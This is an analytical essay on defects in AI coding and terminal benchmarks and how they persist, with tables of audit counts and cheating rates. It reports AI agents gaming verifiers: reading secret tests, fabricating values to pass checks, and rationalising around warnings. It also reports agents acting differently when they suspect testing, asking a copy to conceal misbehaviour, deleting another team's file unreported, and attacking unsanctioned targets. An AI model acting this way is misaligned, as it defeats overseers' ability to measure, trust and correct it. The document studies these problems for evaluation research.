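The makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 reviewed its 89 tasks by hand, checked them with language models and tested them for exploits before release. Within months, its issue trackers held more than 50 open defect reports. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) described version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks.

As in SWE-Bench Pro, many of the repairs made it easier for correct solutions to pass. In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instructions and the verifier disagreed. For example, one verifier required an agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions did not mention this. In 29% of the repaired tasks, limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight. A task could have more than one defect.

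Drift, the remaining type of defect, affected 43% of the repaired tasks. These tasks relied on software packages or websites that had changed since release. In the simple model of flaws from the previous section, drift adds new defects even when the maintainers change nothing. However, it usually makes correct solutions fail rather than creating an exploit.

Some repairs made the verifier stricter, but they seem to have missed at least two tasks with weak checks. Rajan examined 142 passing attempts on Terminal-Bench 2 and found four wrong answers, on two tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent writes a program to draw random samples from any distribution of a certain kind, but the verifier tests it only on the standard bell curve, so programs that fail on lopsided distributions still pass. Version 2.1 did not fix any of the four cases.

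Models have exploited version 2.1 without being told to, though less often than they exploited SWE-Bench Pro. Luo and colleagues confirmed exploits in 10 of the 78 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol passed and in none of the 68 that GPT-6 Astra passed. In one case, a model was supposed to calculate a long code from an image, and it knew the first six characters of the correct code. It made up a number for the calculation that produced a code starting with those characters.

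*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses version 2.1 as the base for experiments with planted exploits, assuming that this version contains fewer unknown exploits. The assumption is plausible but weakly supported, because many of the repairs fixed defects that had made correct solutions fail, rather than exploits.

Version 4.1 did much better in Rajan's test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on 2 of 62 tasks, and only after reading the verifier. One exploit used a custom command to switch off the final check in a proof-checking program. The other was on a code-breaking task, where the secret message came from sentences the agent could read.

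The low rate may reflect changes in how Terminal-Bench reviews its tasks. Zeng and colleagues report that its maintainers now look for exploits with an earlier version of the team's attack-and-patch loop. But Rajan did not run the same attack on the earlier versions of the benchmark, so the result of 2 in 62 does not measure decay. The test was also light, with one attempt per task in each setting. When Zeng and colleagues gave Opus 5 three attempts and the verifier's code, it exploited all 102 unrepaired Terminal-Bench tasks in their study.

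### One audit with three different counts

Even the starting number of exploitable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 of 89. Zhong and colleagues reported 13 in June, and Zeng and colleagues reported 47 in October. All three papers draw on attacks by the same three models and report the same total of 3,632 successful exploits.

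| Report | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | All Terminal-Bench-type tasks | SETA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues (April) | 14 | 90 | 241 | 331 |
| Zhong and colleagues (June) | 13 | 85 | 238 | 323 |
| Zeng and colleagues (October) | 47 | 171 | 238 | 409 |

The October paper does not explain the change. The SETA count stayed at 238 while the other count almost exactly doubled, so the change probably comes from a different way of counting rather than from new attacks.

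Neither duplicate tasks nor a looser standard of proof fully explains the change. Version 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, so a report that applied exploits from one copy to the other would get a higher count. But in the April figures, these two collections and a third that overlaps with them contain only 42 different exploitable tasks, fewer than 47. The October total is also higher than the April audit's list of candidate tasks, which had 395 entries even before stricter checks cut it to 331.

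The figure of 13 or 14 is safer for now, since the papers behind it released the tasks and recordings. The choice of starting count affects whether the flaws appear to decay. If a later audit found 25 exploitable tasks, that would be nearly half the higher count but nearly double 13 or 14.

### Old versions that stay in use

Flawed benchmarks become entrenched partly because people keep using them after learning of the flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended dropping SWE-bench Verified, but in August *Vibe Coding* still described it as the de facto leaderboard benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists it. Epoch AI also upgraded its software for running the benchmark in the same month that OpenAI abandoned it.

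Developers can use an old version of a benchmark to compare a new model with earlier ones, but a repair breaks that comparison. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues had to run 19 agents on both versions to make them comparable, and they tested longer time limits on only some of the agents because of the cost.

The order of the agents barely changed between the versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Someone who only wants to know which model is better therefore has little reason to switch to the repaired version, but the old one is misleading about how many tasks a model can actually do.

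### Copies beyond the maintainer's reach

Copying spreads flaws to places where the original maintainer cannot repair them, so each copy needs its own repair. The version-history leak appeared in SWE-bench, then in SWE-Bench Pro, and also in training environments such as those Qwen's developers used.

The same thing can happen when people combine benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues audited 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks and adapts many tasks to a common format. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of these tasks. One of the bugs made the verifier run the agent's program twice. Shared code can also make repair easier, since one correction fixes every task that uses the current version, but copies downloaded earlier keep the bug.

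Stored training data is even harder to repair. Correcting the tests that let through the wrong fixes Rajan found does not remove those fixes from the data, or undo what a model has already learned from them.

### The cost of a trustworthy repair

Finding exploits has become cheap. Rajan's audit of 400 attempts in Nvidia's training set cost $2.51 in total. Repair costs more because someone has to decide what the task should require and confirm that correct solutions still pass. Engineers spent 404 hours on just the 200 flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and still left weak tests in place.

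The decision not to write new tests probably accounts for some of the 23 exploitable tasks in Rajan's sample. It also meant retiring 33 tasks that better tests could have saved. Automated repair costs little per task, so it may weaken this cause of entrenchment, but the repairs can be wrong, as Rajan's test of the model judge showed.

New tasks can also arrive faster than anyone examines them. Bercovich and colleagues say that AI developers' growing demand for environments pressures suppliers to ship tasks quickly, often without a thorough search for exploits. When they reviewed tasks for one benchmark, they could bypass more than 15% of the verifiers.

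### Developers' interest in high scores

Developers publish SWE-Bench Pro scores when they release models, and customers use the scores to choose between models. Developers have a reason to report a test that rejects correct code, because it lowers their scores. A test that accepts wrong code can raise a score, and an honest user may never notice it.

The pattern of repairs fits this explanation. In the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that were repaired or retired, the main defect hurt correct solutions about seven times as often as it made passing too easy. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also started with tasks that models often failed. But incentives may not be the reason, because people naturally investigate failed attempts and not passes.

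The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others. None of these audits documents a developer that knew about an exploit and kept quiet to protect its score. Poolside investigated its own suspiciously good result, and OpenAI withdrew support for a benchmark it had helped create.

Developers can also cheat when the verifier has no flaws. Zhong and colleagues point out that a developer who controls the software around an agent can slip it the answers, and that no patch to the verifier can prevent this.

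## Changing the model while the flaw stays open

A model can stop exploiting an environment's flaws even if nobody has fixed them. Suppose 20 of an environment's 100 tasks are exploitable and a model exploits half of those, so it cheats on 10% of all tasks. Its successor exploits only one in 50 of the exploitable tasks, which lowers the rate to 0.4%. If a later model exploits half of them again, the rate returns to 10%. If the maintainers had patched 15 of the 20 tasks, that later model would cheat on only 2.5% of all tasks.

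Further training in the same environment can also reverse the fall, because the verifier still rewards the exploit.

### Lower rates in the newest models

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat in at least one independent test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes reward-hacking benchmark results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that the seven models with the lowest reward-hacking rates all come from those two companies. The figures below for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

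| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so developers probably did not train on them. The benchmark also covers behaviour other than exploiting a verifier. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

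In June 2026, OpenAI's best-known problem was instead cheating by its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol's was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

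METR gave no percentage for cheating and used different tasks from Gray Swan, so the two results do not measure a fall from one model to the next. Luo and colleagues offer the closest comparison. On SWE-Bench Pro, they found a drop from 68% to zero between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, though differences in internet access may explain part of it.

Other misbehaviour has not fallen at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated cybersecurity tests in which a model could attack systems outside the permitted targets. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

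A lower rate could also mean that models hide their cheating better. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

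Some evidence suggests that behaviour now depends on whether a model thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The shortcut was available in every run, so removing the line raises Fable 5.2's rate again.

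Across a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had the same rate in Gray Swan's tests. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw that nobody had planted in a Terminal-Bench task. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

### Forbidding the exploit

The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is to tell it not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, an agent has to break into a system and find a secret string called a flag. The puzzles come from past competitions, and many of the solutions are online.

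Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. One prompt did not mention cheating. A standard prompt told the model to exploit the real vulnerability and not to look for the flag online or in the test's own files. A severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program then checked all 1,518 runs for cheating, and a person settled the remaining unclear cases.

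| | No instruction | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Runs with an honest pass | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Cases of searching the web for the solution | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Cases of probing the test infrastructure | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The standard column leaves out Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without attempting the tasks under that prompt.

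Honest passes rose when the team forbade cheating, so some models had been cheating on tasks they could solve honestly. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, but only 8 honestly. Under the standard prompt, which forbids cheating, it passed 20, all honestly, so its total score barely changed while its honest passes more than doubled.

The fall in cheating is harder to interpret, because agents given no instruction had a web search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. *Background*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, explains that for measurement purposes a solution can count as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. On that definition, some of the drop from 33.0% to 18.6% may come from models learning what the rules were. The 8.5% under the severe prompt is a clearer sign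 of disobedience. In seven of those runs, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

Under the severe prompt, web searches fell sharply, but cases of probing the infrastructure, which includes searching the workspace for the flag or reading the task's configuration files, rose slightly. Some of this shift occurred because the heaviest users of web search stopped cheating altogether. But seven models that had not probed before did so under the severe prompt, which looks like displacement caused by an instruction rather than by a patch.

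It is less clear that the prompts made any model cheat more. Kouremetis (2026) says in a shorter blog version, also called *Every Model Cheats*, that four models cheated more when told not to. The full paper reports only a few small increases, none distinguishable from chance. The largest was for Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on 7 tasks without an instruction, 16 under the standard prompt and none under the severe one. With one attempt per task, a model's results can change by about four tasks out of 23 by chance, and even the Gemini increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

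AISI found that every model it checked attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, even though the tests gave models clear rules. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's tests, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without an instruction, 30.4% under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the severe one.

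### Why NIST found so little cheating

Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their 33.0% with an earlier NIST figure, which they give as about 0.3% of Cybench logs. Most of that hundredfold gap arises because the two teams counted different things and tested different models.

The 33.0% includes failed attempts, whereas CAISI's review of old Cybench logs counted tasks that a model solved by finding the answer online. CAISI found only four, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. The nearest equivalent in the Dreadnode data is the 78 passes that involved cheating, out of 506 runs without an instruction, or 15.4%. Using 15.4% instead of 33.0% halves the gap.

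Failed attempts were much more common in the NIST logs too. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. Dreadnode's categories do not include guessing, and neither team counts everything the other would call cheating.

The standard of proof also differed. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the model searched for the puzzle's published solution, whether or not the search helped. The NIST team used several AI reviewers, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes, and reported only detections with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. A label marked cases where cheating led directly to the solution, and people then checked each reported success.

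This procedure probably missed some cases. CAISI acknowledges that it may have, and Kouremetis and colleagues found that their own AI judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages until they added other checks.

The rest of the gap may reflect the models and their tools. CAISI's logs cover models up to GPT-5, and only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent and capable models, managed to find answers online. They had to write commands to do this, whereas Dreadnode's agents had tools made for searching and reading the web. Dreadnode also used only medium-difficulty tasks, while CAISI used all 40. The published results do not show how much each difference contributed, so the two percentages do not establish that cheating rose a hundredfold between 2025 and 2026.

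### Warnings about an exploit nobody has found

Dreadnode named the prohibited methods in its prompts. Maintainers usually don't know which exploits remain, so it would be more useful to test whether a general warning prevents exploits it doesn't list.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tests this by placing a folder with the reference solution and the secret tests in the workspace of each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Software in the workspace records every time an agent opens a planted file, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether it cheated. The researchers ran five models on every task with no warning and with four increasingly detailed warnings.

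| Model | No warning | "There may be a vulnerability" | "There may be an information leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

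(The column headings paraphrase the warnings.)

The vaguest warning is the most realistic. It roughly halved the rate at which four of the models opened the files, so a warning can prevent some use of an exploit even if the person who wrote it had not thought of that exploit. But those models still opened the files on 12% to 25% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by 12 percentage points, although this could be chance because each group had fewer than 90 runs.

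The models often found reasons why a warning did not apply. In one run, Gemini considered whether copying the reference solution was the vulnerability it had been warned about, and decided that copying was legitimate problem-solving. After a warning about a leak, Opus 5 consulted the reference solution to learn how to crack a password, reasoning that the leak was in the test file. When the prompt forbade reading the folder, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts inside it, reasoning that running them was not reading them. This resembles the way plans were reworded to get round patches in the simulated rule systems.

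Not every recorded access was deceptive. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid agents from opening them. The rates could also be too low, because the software detects only the planted exploits, so an agent that exploited another flaw would count as honest.

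In 2025, warnings seem to have worked less well. Rogero reproduces a table of results, apparently from METR, in which a model exploited a task 80% of the time both by default and when asked not to cheat. The rate rose to 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison doesn't establish how much obedience has improved.

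A model's rank also depends on the test. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the specification, four of the five models in the table cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of coding agents, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. Of these four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A low cheating rate in one set of environments, including Gray Swan's, is therefore weak evidence about a model's behaviour in another.

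### Training that permits the exploit

Exploits that stay open during training can affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In the wider pattern, called *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where the narrow behaviour was reward hacking. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

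One response is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer adds a line to the training prompt saying that exploits are allowed, then removes it before people use the model. The exploit still earns reward in training, but an obedient assistant might also use it if the prompt permits it, so the reward no longer favours a model that breaks rules. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour.

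Inoculation is not meant to stop the exploit itself. The model can keep using it throughout training, and the environment will still reward the next model that finds it.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that inoculation had hidden. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers in an unusual format that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When a user asked for the model's name in that format, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of responses.

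When the team restored the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial with a harmless request to be funny when role-playing, and even with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the request to be funny. The effect on wider misbehaviour was smaller. Inoculation reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 11% to 6%, and restoring the prompt raised them to 13%.

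The wording of the inoculation prompt also mattered. When it instead asked for the answer a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, every model stopped claiming to be Hitler unless the test prompt was very similar to the training prompt.

These experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on its own obviously false trivia answers. The model then gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite prompts. Under the exact inoculation prompt, about 12% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning behind each answer also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

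Adding good examples can hide misbehaviour in the same way. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python string, which resembles the training data. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better. The rate with the Python format was then 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format.

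Later work found similar leaks. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), unwanted traits returned under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue, and misbehaviour rose under every test prompt that contained the word. It often rose even when the prompt negated the cue or replaced the word with an English synonym.

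The size of the leak varies between models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of the trivia experiments with Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers in 721, consistent with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues reported for that model and data. The replication used one training run and eight questions, too few to show whether a rarer trigger remained.

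## Where the comparison with markets holds and where it fails

Market anomalies and flawed verifiers both pay whoever finds an error. The table sets out the main parts of the comparison.

| Markets | AI environments | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Optimisation pressure | Both follow the payoff, but only capital shrinks it |
| Price impact | Patching | Both reduce the payoff, but a patch needs someone to make it |
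| Publication of an anomaly | Disclosure of an exploit | Both can lead to closure, but disclosure can also teach models to cheat |
| Trading cost | Repair cost | Both leave errors in place |
| False anomalies | False exploits | Both inflate the first count, but maintainers can test for them |

The comparison holds best for the cost of correcting a flaw. Jacobs and Müller found that anomalies in shares with high arbitrage costs earned higher returns both before and after publication, in the United States and in major foreign markets. Benchmark flaws also stay in place when repairs are expensive, as when the engineers repairing SWE-Bench Pro decided not to write new tests. But a trader keeps the profit from a trade, whereas a benchmark's maintainer pays for a repair that mostly benefits its users. Maintainers may therefore leave a flaw open even when the total benefit of fixing it would exceed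 the cost.

Even in markets, publishing an anomaly does not guarantee that it will close. Jacobs and Müller cite studies in which institutional investors failed to bet against anomalies or even traded in the wrong direction, which would make the mispricing worse. They also cite studies which found that sophisticated investors did exploit anomalies after publication.

The first count includes false discoveries in both fields. In Rajan's first audit, 14 of 49 coding tasks seemed exploitable, but three of them had accepted only the correct fix, so about a fifth of the apparent flaws were false.

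The first two rows of the table match worst.

### Who closes a flaw

A trader can help close an anomaly by trading on it, without caring whether prices are accurate or knowing why a share was too cheap. However, when a model exploits a flaw in a verifier, the verifier doesn't change.

A developer watching the reward also has little reason to suspect a problem. Moya and colleagues write the expected reward as the probability of an accepted correct answer plus the probability of an accepted wrong one. Suppose accepted correct answers fall from 40% of attempts to 30%, while accepted wrong answers rise from 10% to 30%. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the model appears to be improving.

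Closing an exploit therefore depends on someone noticing it, deciding what the task should have required and changing the environment. Zhong and colleagues describe the usual response as manual and reactive. Someone discovers an exploit, removes the submission that used it and patches only that verifier.

In training, the developer has a good reason to do this work because a flawed reward can produce a worse model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that isolated its grading, removed later project history and gave no reward to passing submissions that a model judge identified as exploits. The developer then compared attempts at the same task, looking for suspicious passes and nearly identical code that received different grades. When no attempt succeeded, another judge assessed whether the task was hard or broken.

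A developer can build something that resembles price impact. In the experiment at Tencent by Lu and colleagues, a successful exploit triggered a patch, so using the exploit soon removed its reward. But the patching depended on detectors for particular kinds of cheating, whereas a price responds to any purchase.

Public benchmarks are a harder case, because the developer whose model benefits from an exploit often has no control over the verifier.

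### Whether exploitation leads to repair

Heavy exploitation might still lead to repairs by making flaws easier to see. Poolside found the leak in SWE-Bench Pro because its model's score had jumped implausibly. Luo and colleagues found that exploits were concentrated in a few recurring weaknesses, so maintainers can use one recorded exploit to find a flaw that affects many tasks. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* proposes using exploitation deliberately, by training a model against a draft regulation to expose its loopholes before it takes effect.

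But a successful exploit looks like a success, and people have less reason to investigate a success than a failure. Even defects that make correct work fail can escape notice. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that people had already reviewed, attacked and used widely. Their audit was the first to identify 14 of the 28 as defective, although an outside audit and public reports had covered many of the others.

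Measured against the final repairs, the automated part of their audit had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. It flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed eight defective tasks. These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy, because its findings helped determine which tasks the maintainers repaired.

Some flaws do not show up in attacks. Rajan tested the graders of Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific tasks, by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as by shuffling rows or adding noise. Across 40 tasks and 780 damaged outputs, five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted a table that was missing the locations of the best results.

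None of Rajan's simple attacks had exploited those five graders. A more persistent attacker, with up to an hour per task, also failed on the four it finished. Maintainers who waited for an exploit would have missed these flaws. The flaws may do little harm for now, but a stronger model could exploit them.

Finding a flaw also does not ensure that anyone fixes it. Users had reported the version-history leak in SWE-bench before it turned up in SWE-Bench Pro. Exploitation can therefore expose flaws sooner without speeding up their repair.

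### Who gains from an inflated score

A trader who bets on a false anomaly pays trading costs with no reason to expect a profit, but a developer whose model exploits a benchmark may gain, because customers and investors see the higher score.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a model's rank on leaderboards correlates with its commercial adoption. The paper treats a benchmark made of several datasets as an election in which the datasets vote for models. Training a model on a dataset's test questions is like bribing a voter, and the developer needs to bribe enough voters to win. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the cheapest set of bribes. This offers limited protection, because a developer with enough money can use a more expensive set.

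High scores can also attract more money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and four types of funder. Funders allocated money partly by benchmark score, but customers' satisfaction depended on the models' actual abilities. The benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than customers did, so companies that pursued high scores invested in the wrong mix of abilities.

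Dave and colleagues then hid the benchmark's questions and the weight it gave to each ability. This narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. It shows how capital could increase a measurement error, whereas capital in a stock market tends to reduce a mispricing.

Companies may also try to shape the benchmark itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents an economic model in which a company's incentive to steer a benchmark towards its own strengths grows with the stakes attached to the score and with how easily outsiders can influence the design. High stakes could therefore create new flaws as well as keep old ones open.

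Competition between developers does produce one effect that resembles crowding in markets. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French language models, includes a game in which each developer chooses how much benchmark data to put into training. A developer's gain is

m × (its own level − the average level of the others)

where m measures how much contamination raises scores. The developer also pays costs, including some loss of general ability.

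Suppose m is 3 and, ignoring the model's other costs, each unit of contamination costs 1. If every developer chooses a level of 0.5, each bears a cost of 0.5 and nobody gains an advantage. A developer that stops saves 0.5 but falls behind by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Depending on the size of the gains and costs, the game ends either with no contamination or with every developer at the same positive level. In the second case, competition has removed the advantage from cheating, but the benchmark is still distorted.

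### Correcting a manipulated score

If manipulation predictably distorts a score, the person using the score can correct for it without stopping the manipulation. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) works out the correction for a simple case. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. Charles Goodhart first proposed it in the context of monetary policy.

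In this model, a statistician fits a scoring formula to honest data and publishes it. People then alter their own data to get a better score. Suppose the formula has one input with a positive weight β, and each person maximises their score minus a penalty of (c/2)a² for changing that input by a. The best choice is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c and incurs a penalty of half that much.

If β is 2 and c is 4, each person changes the input by 0.5, giving up 0.5 to gain one point. The statistician can subtract one point from every score to make the predictions accurate again. Everyone is then 0.5 worse off than if nobody manipulated, but the manipulation continues because anyone who stops saves 0.5 and loses one point.

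A flat deduction corrects for manipulation when the difficulty of manipulation depends on the absolute size of the change. If the difficulty depends on the percentage change, the statistician has to reduce the weights instead.

A benchmark's users could similarly discount a score if they knew how much exploits had inflated it. But models differ greatly in how often they exploit the same benchmark, from 0% to 73% of the passed tasks that Luo and colleagues compared on SWE-Bench Pro. A flat discount would unfairly lower the scores of models that used no exploits and still leave the others' scores too high. It would be even less useful in training, which requires identifying the individual attempts that used exploits.

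Hennessy and Goodhart also find that averaging different scoring formulas makes manipulation less costly to society. Suppose one formula gives a weight of 2 to one input, and a second gives the same weight to a different input. Their average gives each input a weight of 1, which halves both the total spent on manipulation and the distortion. This is an argument for judging models on several benchmarks, provided they do not share a flaw.

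Another response is to rely less on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study cases where data become less informative as decisions depend on them more heavily. They conclude that a decision-maker should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than seems best. In the market that Grossman and Stiglitz describe, by contrast, prices become more informative as more traders use information.

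### Whether repeated repair settles down

Maintainers repair a verifier, models adapt to the new version, and the maintainers repair it again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar cycle, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can retrain its model on the new outcomes, but the new model will change the outcomes again.

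In one of their examples, a pattern has strength μ when nobody acts on predictions. Acting on a prediction of strength θ adds εθ, so the pattern's strength in the next round of training is μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2, successive predictions are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and they settle at 0.25, where retraining no longer changes the prediction.

The average error is smallest at a prediction of 0.33 rather than at this stable prediction, because a stronger prediction makes the outcome itself easier to predict. A verifier could also become stable but useless. If it rejected every submission, no exploit would succeed and maintainers would have nothing to patch.

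Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape and small changes to the predictor cause only small changes in the behaviour it predicts. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. AI environments can easily violate the second condition. For example, after a repair to SWE-Bench Pro blocked internet access, Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes forged a software package it could not download.

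The theory also assumes that the same predictor always produces the same behaviour. A new AI model breaks that assumption, because a verifier that worked well with the old model may fail with the new one.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this field, explains that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly behaviour changes, whereas other models start from what people want. Hennessy and Goodhart's model is of the second kind, and it can predict how much people will manipulate only because it assumes that the cost of manipulation is known. Maintainers don't know this cost for an exploit that nobody has found yet, nor do they know how behaviour will change.

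### Complete patches and stronger models

A patch can completely remove the payoff from exploiting a flaw, which arbitrage usually can't do. A good patch also keeps working without further spending, at least until the environment changes, whereas a mispricing can grow again when traders withdraw their money.

Zeng and colleagues began with 295 tasks, drawn from three collections, that Claude Opus 5 could exploit without hints. After their repairs, the model still found an exploit on 94 of the tasks. It failed in all three attempts on the other 201 (68%), though three failures don't prove that a flaw is gone. The average attack success rate can therefore fall while an exploit still earns the full reward on some tasks.

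Luo and colleagues show how a patch can seem complete when it is not. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a patch stopped a recorded command from retrieving protected information from the version history. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the workspace, and one of seven new attempts read it. Repeating the old exploit would not have revealed this copy. After the maintainers removed it, no further attempt reached the protected information.

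Closing every route can also make a task much harder. In another case, three models were supposed to reconstruct the description of a robot but downloaded it instead. Each had found it in a different place, so blocking individual addresses would not have been enough. With the whole network blocked, only one model succeeded in three attempts, and it did so honestly.

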